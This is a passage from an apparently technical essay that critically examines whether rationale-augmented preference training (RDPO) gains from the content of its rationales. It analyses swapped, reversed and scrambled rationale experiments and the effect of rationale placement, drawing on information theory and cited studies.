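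A better measure of a rationale's information is how much it reveals about *other* pairs. A learner that sees "The kidneys" win can't tell whether the annotator prefers shorter answers or answers that stick to the question. Both rules usually favor the same answer, but for different reasons, so a stated reason can distinguish between them much faster than more labels can.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, analyse this situation for reasoning in general. Their learner trains on answers together with the reasoning behind them, and the test counts only its answers, which is closer to RDPO than the theorem above. They compare two candidate rules $h_1$ and $h_2$ by how often both the answer and the reasoning coincide:

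$$I(h_1,h_2) = -\log P(\text{same answer and same reasoning})$$

The "CoT information" is the smallest such value between the true rule and any rule whose answers are wrong more often than a chosen rate. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the CoT information.

Suppose the two rules for the kidney pair give the same verdict on 95% of pairs, but the same verdict *and* the same reason on only 40%. With labels alone, it takes 59 pairs before the wrong rule has less than a 5% chance of fitting every example, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.049$. With reasons, 4 pairs are enough, because $0.4^4 \approx 0.026$. Altabaa and colleagues treat the case where the reasons vary independently of the rule for the answers as one with no such reduction. They also show that if the learner can represent the right answers but can never reproduce the reasoning, training it to match both may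 give no guarantee about its answers, even though training on answers alone would work.

The large saving requires the reason to come from the same rule as the verdict. A person explaining their own choice may meet that requirement, but a language model that sees only the pair and the label can meet it only by guessing. An annotator who likes short answers and one who dislikes digressions both choose "The kidneys", so the model receives the same input and writes the same kind of rationale for both. The rationale may state what usually motivates people, but it contains no evidence about a particular annotator's actual motive $M$ beyond the pair and the label, so $I(M;R \mid S,Z) = 0$.

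A rationale can still add outside knowledge. One written by a stronger model may state that the kidneys secrete erythropoietin, or that annotators tend to mark down padded responses. If the learner has not already learned these facts, the rationale gives it new information, which comes from the teacher model rather than the annotator.

A model's self-generated rationales contain no outside information. Apart from random choices of wording, the text is determined by the pair, the label and weights that the learner already has, so by the standard measure it adds zero bits about any future preference. Just and colleagues still report gains from self-generated rationales, so either the gains have nothing to do with the reasons given, or the standard measure is incomplete.

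### Information that a model can use

What the standard measure leaves out is the cost of computation. Claude Shannon's information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text, since such a reader can always break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that reader with a limited set $V$ of available models. Their $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log-loss that any model in $V$ can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $X$, and the usable information is

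$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

where $H_V(Y)$ is the loss without $X$. If $V$ contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information again. With a realistic $V$, the encrypted message carries almost no usable information and the plain text carries a lot. Decryption has therefore *created* usable information, although by Shannon's measure no processing of a message can add to what it reveals.

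Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, made usable information easy to estimate. They fine-tune one copy of a model with the input and another with an empty input, then compare the log-probabilities that the two copies give to the right labels on held-out examples. The result depends on the model as well as the text. It can also be insensitive to features that matter a great deal to people. For example, word order had only a limited effect on the estimate for a well-known test of whether one sentence follows from another. A scrambled rationale might therefore keep much of its usable information on some tasks.

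Suppose a prompt asks whether 8,051 is prime, the chosen response is "No", and the rationale is "83 × 97 = 8,051". A reader with unlimited computing power learns nothing from the rationale. Someone working by hand would have to try 23 primes, from 2 up to 83, to find the factors, but the rationale gives them the factors, which they can check with one multiplication. This helps only with 8,051. If the rationale also says that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and therefore (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), it shows a shortcut that works for other numbers.

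The kidney rationale can also record the result of earlier computation. To write it, Mistral had to compare the two answers and identify a difference, and RDPO then trains the weights to reproduce that result. A larger model that can already detect the excess detail might gain nothing from the same 46-word rationale.

The amount of computation stored in data doesn't determine how much a model can learn from it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) with cellular automata, which are rows of binary cells that update repeatedly by a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates. The updates took the same amount of computation under each rule, but the models learned rule 15 almost at once, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54. Only rule 54 produced much structure that they could learn.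 Likewise, a rationale may be too obvious to teach a model anything, or may depend on reasoning that the model can't follow.

Usable information, unlike Shannon information, also depends on the direction of prediction. By Shannon's measure, a rationale reveals exactly as much about the label as the label reveals about the rationale. The difference matters here because Just and colleagues analysed one direction and trained in the other. Finzi and colleagues compared two orders of the same chess data. Predicting the final board from the moves is a simple calculation, while predicting the moves from the final board is harder. With enough computation, models trained in the harder order had a higher loss but learned more structure. Predicting a reason from a verdict may similarly teach more than predicting a verdict that the rationale's opening words already state. Chess experiments can't establish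 this for preferences, but the direction of prediction is a more promising explanation of RDPO's gains than the generalization bounds.

This makes content and computation harder to separate. A rationale swapped in from another pair stores as much computation as the real one, but its results are about that other pair. If real rationales beat swapped ones by more than any harm the swapped ones cause, then part of the gain depends on the stored results fitting the pair. That would count as an effect of content, even if the learner could have worked out those results itself with more computing time.

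To test whether a stronger teacher's rationales save a model work or give it outside knowledge, researchers could let the baseline model spend the same computation working out its own reasons. If the baseline caught up with a model trained on the teacher's rationales, those rationales had mainly saved work. When a model already writes its own rationales, as in Just and colleagues' main experiments, the rationales come from the learner's own extra computation, and this baseline is RDPO with the computation for writing them included. Writing them takes about 12% of the operations per pair at the lengths used in the earlier calculation.

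## The rationale-DPO experiments and the test with swapped rationales

Just and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on rationales written by models of similar size. Almost all of these models beat their DPO counterparts, even though a model's own rationales give it no new information in Shannon's sense. The figures below come from the 2024 version of the paper, in which they also claimed that rationales reduce verbosity and hallucination (false statements presented as fact). The abstract of their 2025 revision, *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment*, no longer mentions verbosity or hallucination but keeps the claims of faster learning and better final models.

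### The RDPO loss and its weight

DPO raises the probability of the recorded preference. RDPO raises the joint probability of the preference and the rationale $r$, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l,\, r \mid x) = p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\; p(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

In the second factor, the condition $y_w \succ y_l$ means that the model sees both responses and knows which one won. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the first part of that sum is the DPO loss. For the second part, Just and colleagues use the model under training as the writer of the rationale, and they multiply the term by a weight $\gamma$:

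$$L_{\text{RDPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is plain DPO, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is the joint log-likelihood. The main experiments use $\gamma = 2$, so the rationale gets twice the weight that the derivation implies.

The gradient shows how the two parts compete for control of the weights:

$$\nabla L_{\text{RDPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(d_w - d_l)\big)\,\nabla \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} \;-\; \gamma\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

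Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start of training $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, so the factor on each response token is 0.05. This factor shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair, and in the earlier kidney example it had fallen to 0.038. The factor on the rationale stays at $\gamma$, which is 2 here. If the code sums the log-probabilities of the rationale's tokens, each token has a factor of 2, which is 40 times the starting factor on a response token, and RDPO mostly trains the model to write rationales. If the code averages over a 60-token rationale, each token has a factor of 2/60, or 0.033, which is slightly less than DPO's, and RDPO is DPO with a moderate addition.

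The code that Just and colleagues released makes this harder to settle. Its example command sets $\gamma$ to 0.001, which is 2,000 times smaller than the value in the paper. Even if the paper's value applies to an average and the code's to a sum, that difference explains only a factor of 60 for a rationale of this length, leaving a factor of about 33 unexplained.

### The data, the models and their opponents

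Just and colleagues took 12,000 training pairs and 512 test prompts from each of two datasets, Orca DPO Pairs and UltraFeedback. Intel, which published the Orca pairs, took the chosen responses from OpenAI's models and had Llama-2-13B-chat write the rejected ones, so no person chose between them. Each response was labeled as chosen or rejected because of the model that wrote it, and a rationale can only describe some difference between the responses that tends to go with the difference in models.

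They trained Mistral-7B-v0.1, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Zephyr-7B-Beta and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but most of the results are for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with rationales it wrote. They first ran one epoch (a single pass over the data) of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The resulting model was both the frozen reference model and the first opponent. They then ran one epoch of DPO or RDPO on between 1,000 and 12,000 pairs. The second opponent was a DPO model trained on enough pairs for its win rate to level off, which was 11,000 for Orca and 12,000 for UltraFeedback. GPT-4o judged all these comparisons.

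The rationales were either general or detailed. A general rationale, such as the 46-word text about the kidneys, explains the preference at a high level. A detailed rationale, such as the 88-word text for the same pair, refers to specifics of the prompt and the responses.

### How far RDPO got ahead

On Orca, DPO's win rate against the supervised model rose with more data and settled around 60% at 9,000 pairs. RDPO reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. Its share of draws stayed low and steady, so the additional wins replaced losses. RDPO had a similar lead on UltraFeedback, where DPO got worse as the training data grew. Against the finished DPO models, RDPO was ahead after training on 1,000 pairs, and with more data it won over 60% of comparisons on both datasets.

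By the earlier estimate, DPO used more compute than RDPO to reach 60%, so extra compute can't explain RDPO's early lead. RDPO's later lead is less secure, because DPO would need about 20,200 pairs to match RDPO's compute on all 12,000, and its largest run used 12,000. DPO had stopped improving by then, so more pairs might not have helped. But Just and colleagues took DPO's settings from an existing code library, while they tried six values of $\gamma$ for RDPO.

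More passes over the same rationales didn't help either. After one, two and three epochs, RDPO with general rationales won 76%, 75% and 74% of comparisons against DPO. With detailed rationales it won 74%, 71% and 74%. If the model had just needed more gradient steps, tripling them should have had some effect, although repeated text tests this less well than fresh text would.

They also varied who wrote the rationales. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the smaller Phi-3-Mini each wrote a set for Orca, and they then trained the first two models on all three sets. The win rates against DPO were similar, and slightly higher when a model trained on its own rationales. The gain therefore doesn't require a stronger teacher, but the result also weakens the case that the gain comes from the rationales' content. The three models presumably gave different reasons for many of the same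 pairs (Mistral alone gave two incompatible ones for the kidneys), and it made little difference which reasons the model learned.

In another test they added rationales to ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. On Orca, the version with rationales won 55% of comparisons and plain ORPO won 43%. ORPO's loss already includes a language-modelling term on the chosen response, so having a language-modelling loss can't fully explain the gain. The rationale could still help by supplying more text, or text with both responses in view.

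### A tenfold change in weight, and a tie for Zephyr

If rationales help because of what the model learns from them, one might expect their weight, $\gamma$, to matter. Just and colleagues trained three models on Orca with $\gamma$ at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 10, and compared each with DPO. The table gives the range and mean of the six win rates for each model.

| Model | General rationales | Detailed rationales |
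|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 60–63%, mean 61.5% | 60–66%, mean 62.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 55–62%, mean 57.0% | 56–60%, mean 57.5% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 55–58%, mean 56.2% | 48–51%, mean 50.0% |

No row has a clear trend, possibly because the rationale term already dominates at $\gamma = 1$. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the size of each update, so once one term determines the update's direction, giving that term more weight changes little. The informative values of $\gamma$ would then lie between 0 and 1, but the sweep includes no values in that range.

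Zephyr's results are the best evidence for content in these experiments. Zephyr beat DPO by a modest margin with general rationales but gained nothing from detailed ones, which are longer and so give the model more tokens and more gradient under the same loss. Each win rate has an error of about 2 points, but all six results with general rationales are at 55% or above and all six with detailed ones are at 51% or below. The runs share test prompts and an opponent, so the six results in each group are not independent. Still, if only the amount of text mattered, the detailed rationales would have done better than the general ones.

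Just and colleagues suggest that Zephyr needs better rationales. Its developers had already trained it with DPO, so it may also have had less to learn from detailed explanations of ordinary preferences.

The win rates against DPO differ between parts of the paper. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on Orca, the main comparison gives over 60%, while the sweep gives 57% at the same $\gamma$. That gap is small enough to be noise. The 76% in the epoch test is harder to attribute to noise, because it is 10 points above the highest of the 36 win rates in the sweep. The table for the epoch test names neither the model nor the dataset. The model could be Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the sweep leaves out, or the dataset could be UltraFeedback, where DPO deteriorated with more data and may have been easier to beat. Either could explain the gap without an error in the paper, but the epoch figures are still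 only useful for comparing one epoch with another, not for estimating how far RDPO beats DPO.

### Swapped and reversed rationales

To test whether relevance matters, Just and colleagues shuffled the detailed rationales among the training examples. The question about hormones might now come with an explanation of how to format facts about the football club Ajax. The model trained on the original rationales won 99% of comparisons against the model trained on the shuffled ones.

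To test whether the rationales' correctness mattered, they reversed the meaning of each general rationale. The model trained on these reversed rationales won 10% of comparisons, lost 87% and drew the rest.

They conclude that the quality of rationales matters for preference learning. The results do show that bad rationales can ruin a model. But they report comparing the two damaged models only with the RDPO model that used the original rationales, not with plain DPO or the supervised model. The 99% therefore combines the benefit of good rationales with the harm from bad ones.

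Each share can be roughly estimated if the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, because odds then multiply along a chain of opponents. Suppose the original RDPO model beats DPO 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. RDPO beats the swapped model at 99 to 1, so DPO should beat the swapped model at 99/1.5, or 66 to 1, which is a win rate of 98.5%. By the same reasoning, DPO should beat the reversed model about 85% of the time. Even the supervised model, which had no preference training, should beat the swapped model about 98% of the time, because RDPO beats the supervised model only about 66% of the time. On the log-odds scale, RDPO's advantage over DPO makes up about 9% of the distance between original and swapped rationales, and the harm that swapped rationales do relative to DPO makes up the other 91%.

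(A judge's win rates don't always chain this neatly. RDPO with 1,000 pairs already beats the finished DPO model, for instance, yet it takes 3,000 pairs to equal DPO's record against the supervised model. But it would be very strange for a model to lose 99 comparisons in 100 to the original RDPO model and still hold its own against DPO, which that same model beats only about 60% of the time.)

The damage could come from the loss itself. The model reads a question and two answers about hormones, and training then rewards it for writing about a football club. On the next pair, the text is again about something unrelated. The easiest thing for the model to learn is to ignore the preceding text when it writes, and a model that does this with users' questions will lose to nearly any opponent. This explanation doesn't involve preferences, so the mismatch would do the same harm if the swapped texts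 were recipes.

Reversed rationales stay on topic, which may be why the model trained on them did better than the one trained on swapped rationales. If learning the true reason mattered most, reversal should have done more harm than swapping, because it teaches the wrong reason for every pair, while a swapped rationale mostly teaches nothing about the pair. However, the comparison is imperfect because the swapped rationales were detailed and the reversed ones were general.

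That choice also made the swap test less informative. Swapping general rationales would have broken the match between each rationale and its pair but kept most of the shared criteria, and it probably wouldn't have taught the model to change the subject. If a model trained that way had still beaten DPO, the gain would have come from a few criteria that recur across the dataset, or from the extra text, and hardly at all from reasons specific to each pair.

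### Shorter answers and a judge who wants concision

The judge is told to favour concise answers, which further complicates the comparison because RDPO's answers are far shorter than DPO's. The table gives average lengths in characters.

| Dataset | Chosen responses in the data | Rejected responses in the data | DPO model's answers | RDPO model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 784 | 978 | 2,021 | 364 |
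| UltraFeedback | 1,305 | 1,124 | 2,066 | 1,299 |

On Orca, the DPO model's answers are more than five times as long as the RDPO model's. The DPO model's answers are more than twice as long as even the rejected responses in the training data, while the RDPO model's are less than half as long as the chosen ones.

RDPO may have learned brevity from the content of the rationales, since all three general rationales that Just and colleagues print as examples fault the rejected response for including too much. It may also have learned it from their length. The general rationale for the kidney pair has about 310 characters and the detailed one about 600, and RDPO's answers on Orca average 364. A model that spends much of its training writing a short paragraph and then stopping could carry that habit over to its answers. Neutral text of the same length would then have the same effect. The UltraFeedback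 results don't fit the length explanation, because RDPO's answers there are almost exactly as long as the chosen responses. RDPO can also write at length on request, and in one printed example it produces a full news article.

How much brevity contributed to the win rates is uncertain. In a study of plans that help people answer questions, Fumeng Yang and co-authors found that brevity was strongly linked to which plans people and models preferred, but didn't predict which plans helped. GPT-4o didn't just pick the shorter answer, though. DPO's 2,021-character answers beat the supervised model's about 60% of the time, even though the supervised model was trained to imitate 784-character responses and presumably writes much shorter answers than DPO. RDPO's margin over DPO is also modest for a model with a fivefold advantage in concision, one of the three stated criteria. Either GPT-4o gave concision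 little weight, or RDPO's short answers were judged less helpful. Comparing only prompts where the two answers had similar lengths would help settle this.

Just and colleagues also tested factual recall without relying on the judge's preferences, using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers. After training on Orca, the DPO model matched the known answer exactly on 34.9% of questions and the RDPO model on 35.7%. After training on UltraFeedback, the figures were 31.5% and 33.1%. They took this as a sign of fewer hallucinations, but the differences are small, and the news articles printed in the paper also give reason for doubt. The prompt was a one-sentence summary about two cricketers, Jack Tector and Nathan Smith, that didn't give their ages. The DPO model's article gave Tector's age as 23 and Smith's as 21, while the RDPO model's article gave Tector's as 21 and Smith's as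 23.

Their results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, are stronger evidence against the brevity explanation. AlpacaEval reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates the win rate if both answers were equally long. DPO raised the win rates of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and RDPO raised them more. With ORPO, Mistral fell below its original score, and adding rationales lifted it above that score. The judge on this benchmark usually favours long answers, and the RDPO models wrote shorter answers than the original models, so brevity alone would not have raised their raw win rates.

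On AlpacaEval, however, the original, DPO and RDPO versions of both models all averaged between 1,627 and 1,899 characters. RDPO's answers were therefore more than four times as long as on the Orca test prompts, although the training pairs came from the same dataset. AlpacaEval's prompts may call for longer answers, or the models may have been trained with a different $\gamma$. The instructions that Just and colleagues published with their code show how to run AlpacaEval on the model trained with $\gamma = 0.001$. If the scores in the paper also come from that setting, the rationales had far less influence on those models than on the ones in the Orca comparison. The AlpacaEval gains would then be weak evidence about whether brevity helped RDPO win on Orca.

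### Why general rationales taught faster

The model needed fewer preference pairs to reach a high win rate against the supervised model when it was trained with general rationales than with detailed ones. Just and colleagues attribute this to the criteria that general rationales share, which the model can learn quickly and apply elsewhere.

Research on preference data makes this plausible. *What's in My Human Feedback?* examined seven preference datasets and found that a few features, each describable in plain language, carry most of the signal that black-box models use to predict preferences. These features differ between datasets. For example, Reddit users like informality and jokes, while the annotators of two other datasets dislike them. If a few criteria decide most pairs in a dataset, a model will learn them sooner from rationales that keep naming them than from rationales full of facts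 about particular topics, such as kidneys or football clubs.

There are also less interesting explanations. General rationales are shorter and more alike, so the model can learn to predict them sooner, and more of each later update then goes toward learning the preferences. They also seem more likely to recommend brevity, which the judge is instructed to reward.

The results at the end of training are harder to explain if the model learns the content of the rationales. In the sweep over $\gamma$, general and detailed rationales gave nearly the same average win rates on both Mistral models. Yet the two kinds can give conflicting advice, as they do about the value of detail in the kidney pair. If models learned this advice, training on one kind should produce more concise writing than training on the other, and the win rates should differ under a judge that values concision. Perhaps such conflicts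 are rare, and both kinds mostly teach the model to answer the question. Or perhaps the advice contributes little to the gain on these models, and an on-topic paragraph after each pair is enough. Comparing output lengths after training on each kind would help decide between these explanations, but the paper reports only one RDPO length per dataset.

### The runs that would settle it

The most useful missing run would train on neutral text with the same loss, length and position as the rationale. The swap test suggests that this text should relate to the prompt. Unrelated text, such as encyclopedia passages, might teach the model to ignore its input, as the swapped rationales may have done. A description of the two responses that takes no side would be safer. For the kidney pair, it could state that one response names the kidneys, and that the other names the kidneys and also covers blood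 filtration and salt balance. This description keeps the topic, the vocabulary and the comparison, and leaves out only the verdict and the reason. If RDPO clearly beat a model trained on such descriptions, the reasons would account for the difference.

The experiments also lack a DPO run that uses as much compute as RDPO, at least for the larger training sets. A fair comparison would tune DPO's settings as carefully as RDPO's.

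Removing the DPO term and keeping only the loss on the rationale would test whether RDPO needs the preference term. Results with $\gamma$ at 10 were about the same as at 1, so that term may contribute very little, and a model trained only to explain preferences might do nearly as well as RDPO. That would be surprising, and it would mean RDPO's advantage over DPO comes from replacing most of DPO's training signal rather than adding to it.

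Research on DPO without rationales suggests comparing RDPO with one more baseline, DPO with an added language-modelling loss on the *chosen response*. This baseline has the same kind of loss as RDPO and about as many extra tokens, all from text already in the dataset. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that how well DPO works depends largely on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. They also show that an online form of DPO, in which the model keeps generating new responses during training, effectively reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If DPO's gains come mostly from good examples, the added baseline may be the right comparison for RDPO. Rationales still helped in the ORPO experiment, which comes close to this comparison, but ORPO also differs from DPO in other ways.

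Quality scores might also provide some of the benefit of rationales. In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relabelled preference pairs so that the model trains with the responses' quality scores as part of its input. Unlike a preference label, a score indicates how good each response is, but it doesn't explain why. They report consistent and considerable gains over DPO, along with ablations to show that the method does more than enlarge the dataset. If scores improved DPO as much as rationales on the same pairs, a large part of RDPO's gain would not depend on explanations.

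Each of these runs would take little compute. Just and colleagues report that training on 12,000 pairs took two to three GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s and that generating answers to the 512 test prompts took about ten minutes. They had three A100s, so they could have run most of the missing comparisons in a day.

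## Rationales placed after the answer, and what survives when their words are scrambled

Some of the comparisons missing for RDPO exist for a simpler task, answering multiple-choice questions. Wadhwa and colleagues trained small models on questions, answers and rationales, put each rationale either before or after the answer, and corrupted the rationales in various ways. Scrambling a rationale's words severely hurt performance when the rationale came before the answer. When it came after, the scrambled words helped nearly as much as the original sentence, but words chosen without regard to the question didn't help.

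### How text after an answer can improve the answer

A language model writes from left to right, so each token can depend only on the tokens before it. If a rationale $r$ comes before the answer $y$ to a question $x$, training raises

$$p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r)$$

At test time the model then has to write a rationale of its own and choose an answer with that text in context. If the answer comes first, training raises

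$$p(y \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, y)$$

and the model answers from the question alone. It can stop there, because nothing it writes afterwards can change the answer. Any improvement must already be in the weights.

RDPO has the second form, with the preference in place of $y$, so experiments with rationales after the answer are the ones relevant to it.

A rationale placed after the answer can't affect that answer when the model is responding to a question, which is why *SCOTT* (2023), a method for training small models to explain their answers, avoids this order. But during training, the rationale can still affect how the model learns to answer. Suppose the question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, and the rationale is that bodybuilders have more strength. To predict the word "strength", the model uses its internal representation of the question. The gradient from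 that word updates the weights that produce this representation, which the model also uses to choose its answer.

The rationale-first order also has a drawback for small models, as *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024) points out. The teacher's rationale usually reveals the answer, so the student learns to rely on the rationale and neglect the question. A mistake in the student's own rationale can then carry over into its answer.

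### Nine comparisons of order

Wadhwa and colleagues trained three student models: GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. Mistral-7B-Instruct was given the correct answers and wrote the rationales. The questions came from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, five options), OpenBookQA (elementary science, four options) and QuaRel (physical comparisons, two options). Each run continued until ten successive checks showed no real improvement, so the students trained without rationales were not stopped too early. The table gives accuracy in percent.

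| Questions | Student | No rationale | Before answer | After answer | Scrambled, before | Scrambled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 34.6 | 69.6 |
| | Phi-1.5 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.6 | 19.4 | 72.2 |
| | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 70.6 | 72.6 | 25.8 | 71.1 |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-2 | 60.2 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 41.6 | 70.2 |
| | Phi-1.5 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 72.5 | 38.8 | 69.5 |
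| | Gemma-2B | 58.2 | 65.9 | 68.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 |
| QuaRel | GPT-2 | 59.1 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 32.9 | 70.6 |
| | Phi-1.5 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 45.3 | 81.0 |
| | Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.9 | 78.2 | 20.5 | 76.5 |
| Mean | | 64.9 | 69.9 | 73.2 | 32.7 | 72.0 |

Rationales added 5.0 points on average when placed before the answer and 8.3 when placed after it. Placing them after the answer did better in all nine comparisons. The test sets have between 500 and 1,140 questions, so any single gap of a point or two could be noise, but nine gaps in the same direction are less likely to be. The students evidently didn't need to write out reasons at test time to benefit from training on them.

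Even the students trained to give the rationale first may have had little chance to reason before answering, though. In the prompt that Wadhwa and colleagues gave Mistral, every sample rationale opens with a phrase like "The answer is B because". A student that imitates this names its answer at the fourth word, before giving any reason. One of the training examples printed in the paper lacks this opening, so some rationales may not have it. The comparison is good evidence that rationales can help through training alone, but weaker evidence that reasoning before answering wouldn't have helped more.

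Wadhwa and colleagues also used a tool that estimates, at each layer of GPT-2, which token the model is about to write. For questions that all three versions of GPT-2 answered correctly, they found the layer from which the right answer had a probability above 0.6 in 80% of cases. This was layer 44 for the version trained without rationales, 39 for the rationale-first version and 32 for the answer-first version. Reaching the answer at an earlier layer doesn't make it more accurate, but the result suggests that the rationales placed after the answer changed how GPT-2 processes the question.

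### Why scrambling ruins the first placement

When Wadhwa and colleagues scrambled the words of rationales placed before the answer, mean accuracy fell to 32.7%, about half the score without rationales. On QuaRel, where guessing between two options gives 50%, all three students scored lower, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. In a related test with masked words, students trained on heavily masked rationales wrote mask tokens until they reached the length limit.

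Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found the same problem in models of 124 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems with each solution placed before the answer. In-distribution accuracy was 100.0% with correct solutions, 87.6% with no solution, 81.7% with solutions swapped between problems and 66.6% with fully scrambled ones. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on fully scrambled solutions scored 4.8%, below the roughly 15% it would have scored by always answering "zero". Models trained on heavily scrambled solutions often never finished writing on the hardest problems. When only the first tenth of the sentences were scrambled, accuracy was still 99.9%.

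Most of the damage therefore probably comes from the model having to write nonsense before it answers, and it reveals little about whether a model can learn anything from the scrambled words. Placing them after the answer removes this problem, and GPT-2 then scored 69.6% on CommonsenseQA, against 70.9% with the intact rationale.

### Fifteen words are enough, if they are the right ones

Rationales placed after the answer kept 7.1 points of their 8.3-point gain when their words were scrambled. The scrambled versions scored slightly below the intact ones in all nine comparisons, so coherent word order probably helps, but only by about a point.

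That is surprising, because scrambling makes a text much harder to predict. The rationales here average 36 tokens. If those tokens are all different, specifying their order takes $\log_2(36!) \approx 138$ bits, almost 4 bits per token, and a student model can't learn to predict that order if the shuffle is truly random. The shuffles may have been milder, since the scrambled rationale printed in the paper is almost the original sentence backwards, which leaves most neighbouring words next to each other.

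A second test of order doesn't have this weakness. Wadhwa and colleagues reduced each rationale to the 15 tokens that most influenced a model's final answer. They found these tokens by applying a method called integrated gradients to a version of GPT-2 trained to write the rationale before the answer. The method moves the input in small steps from a neutral starting point to the real text and adds up how much each token shifts the model's output. For the pitching question, the result was roughly "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster". They then trained the students with these tokens placed after the answer, either in their original order or shuffled.

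| Text after the answer | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| Full rationale | 73.2% |
| Full rationale, scrambled | 72.0% |
| 15 key tokens | 74.2% |
| 15 key tokens, shuffled | 73.8% |
| 15 words most similar to the answer | 64.8% |

The last row reports the most important control in the paper. For each question, Wadhwa and colleagues replaced the rationale with the 15 words closest in meaning to the correct answer, according to a standard set of word vectors. Students trained on these words had as much extra text as those trained on key tokens, in the same position and under the same loss, but they gained nothing. Extra text and extra gradient therefore can't explain the 9-point advantage of the key tokens. A word such as "strength" helps because it connects *this* question to its answer, whereas a synonym for "bodybuilder" would follow that answer whatever the question.

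It is less certain that the key tokens are special. Fifteen tokens are about 41% of an average rationale. When Wadhwa and colleagues randomly masked words in rationales placed after the answer, some of the gain survived until they had masked more than 60% of the words, which leaves about the same number, so fifteen words picked at random might have done nearly as well.

Human annotators chose less useful words than the gradient method did. For QuaRel, paid annotators marked as many as 15 words in each rationale that they thought necessary to answer the question. Training on those words gained 3.7 points on average, compared with 7.9 for the gradient-selected tokens and 7.1 for the full rationale. Wadhwa and colleagues caution that a different annotation task might have produced better choices.

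In a separate filler test, GPT-2 had a fixed number of "unknown" tokens instead of a rationale. Accuracy rose, in some cases substantially, up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and eventually declined, never reaching the level of real rationales. But these fillers came *before* the answer, so they also gave GPT-2 extra steps at test time. The closest equivalent with text after the answer is the heaviest masking, which blanked up to 90% of the added text and eliminated the gain. Because a student model soon learns to predict blanks, the test with similar words is a better control for computation when the added text follows the answer.

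### Scrambling and swapping remove different things

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), which studies worked examples in prompts, distinguishes a rationale's relevance from its coherence. A rationale is relevant if its parts are based on the question, and coherent if its steps are ordered so that later ones can build on earlier ones. Scrambling the rationale for the pitching question destroys its coherence but keeps words such as "strength" and "throw". Swapping in a rationale from another question removes relevance, but the new rationale may still be a sound explanation of, for example, why a car gets warmer on sand than in a parking lot.

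Relevance mattered much more than coherence when the rationale came after the answer, but the evidence points more the other way when it comes before. Puduppully and colleagues' models did better with swapped solutions than with fully scrambled ones. Valmeekam and colleagues found that swapped records did as well as correct ones in their maze experiments, and they report largely consistent results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a much larger pretrained model. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes Llama and Qwen models that answered questions better after training on incorrect reasoning than on correct reasoning. For long worked solutions, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that shuffling the steps did far more damage than putting errors inside them. Inserting steps from other problems was also very harmful,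 so relevance can still matter. A disordered list of the right words can help a model that writes the text after answering, or never writes it, but a model that must write the text first needs text it can write in an orderly way.

This contrast partly explains why swapped rationales hurt RDPO so much. Swapping removed the relevant words and whatever the model could have learned from them. But that loss alone should only have returned the model to about DPO's level, just as Wadhwa and colleagues' students stayed at their baseline with the 15 similar words.

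The rest of the damage probably comes from learning to ignore the prompt. This spoils free-text answers but couldn't hurt the multiple-choice students, because they only had to produce a letter and did so before any of the odd text.

### Larger students

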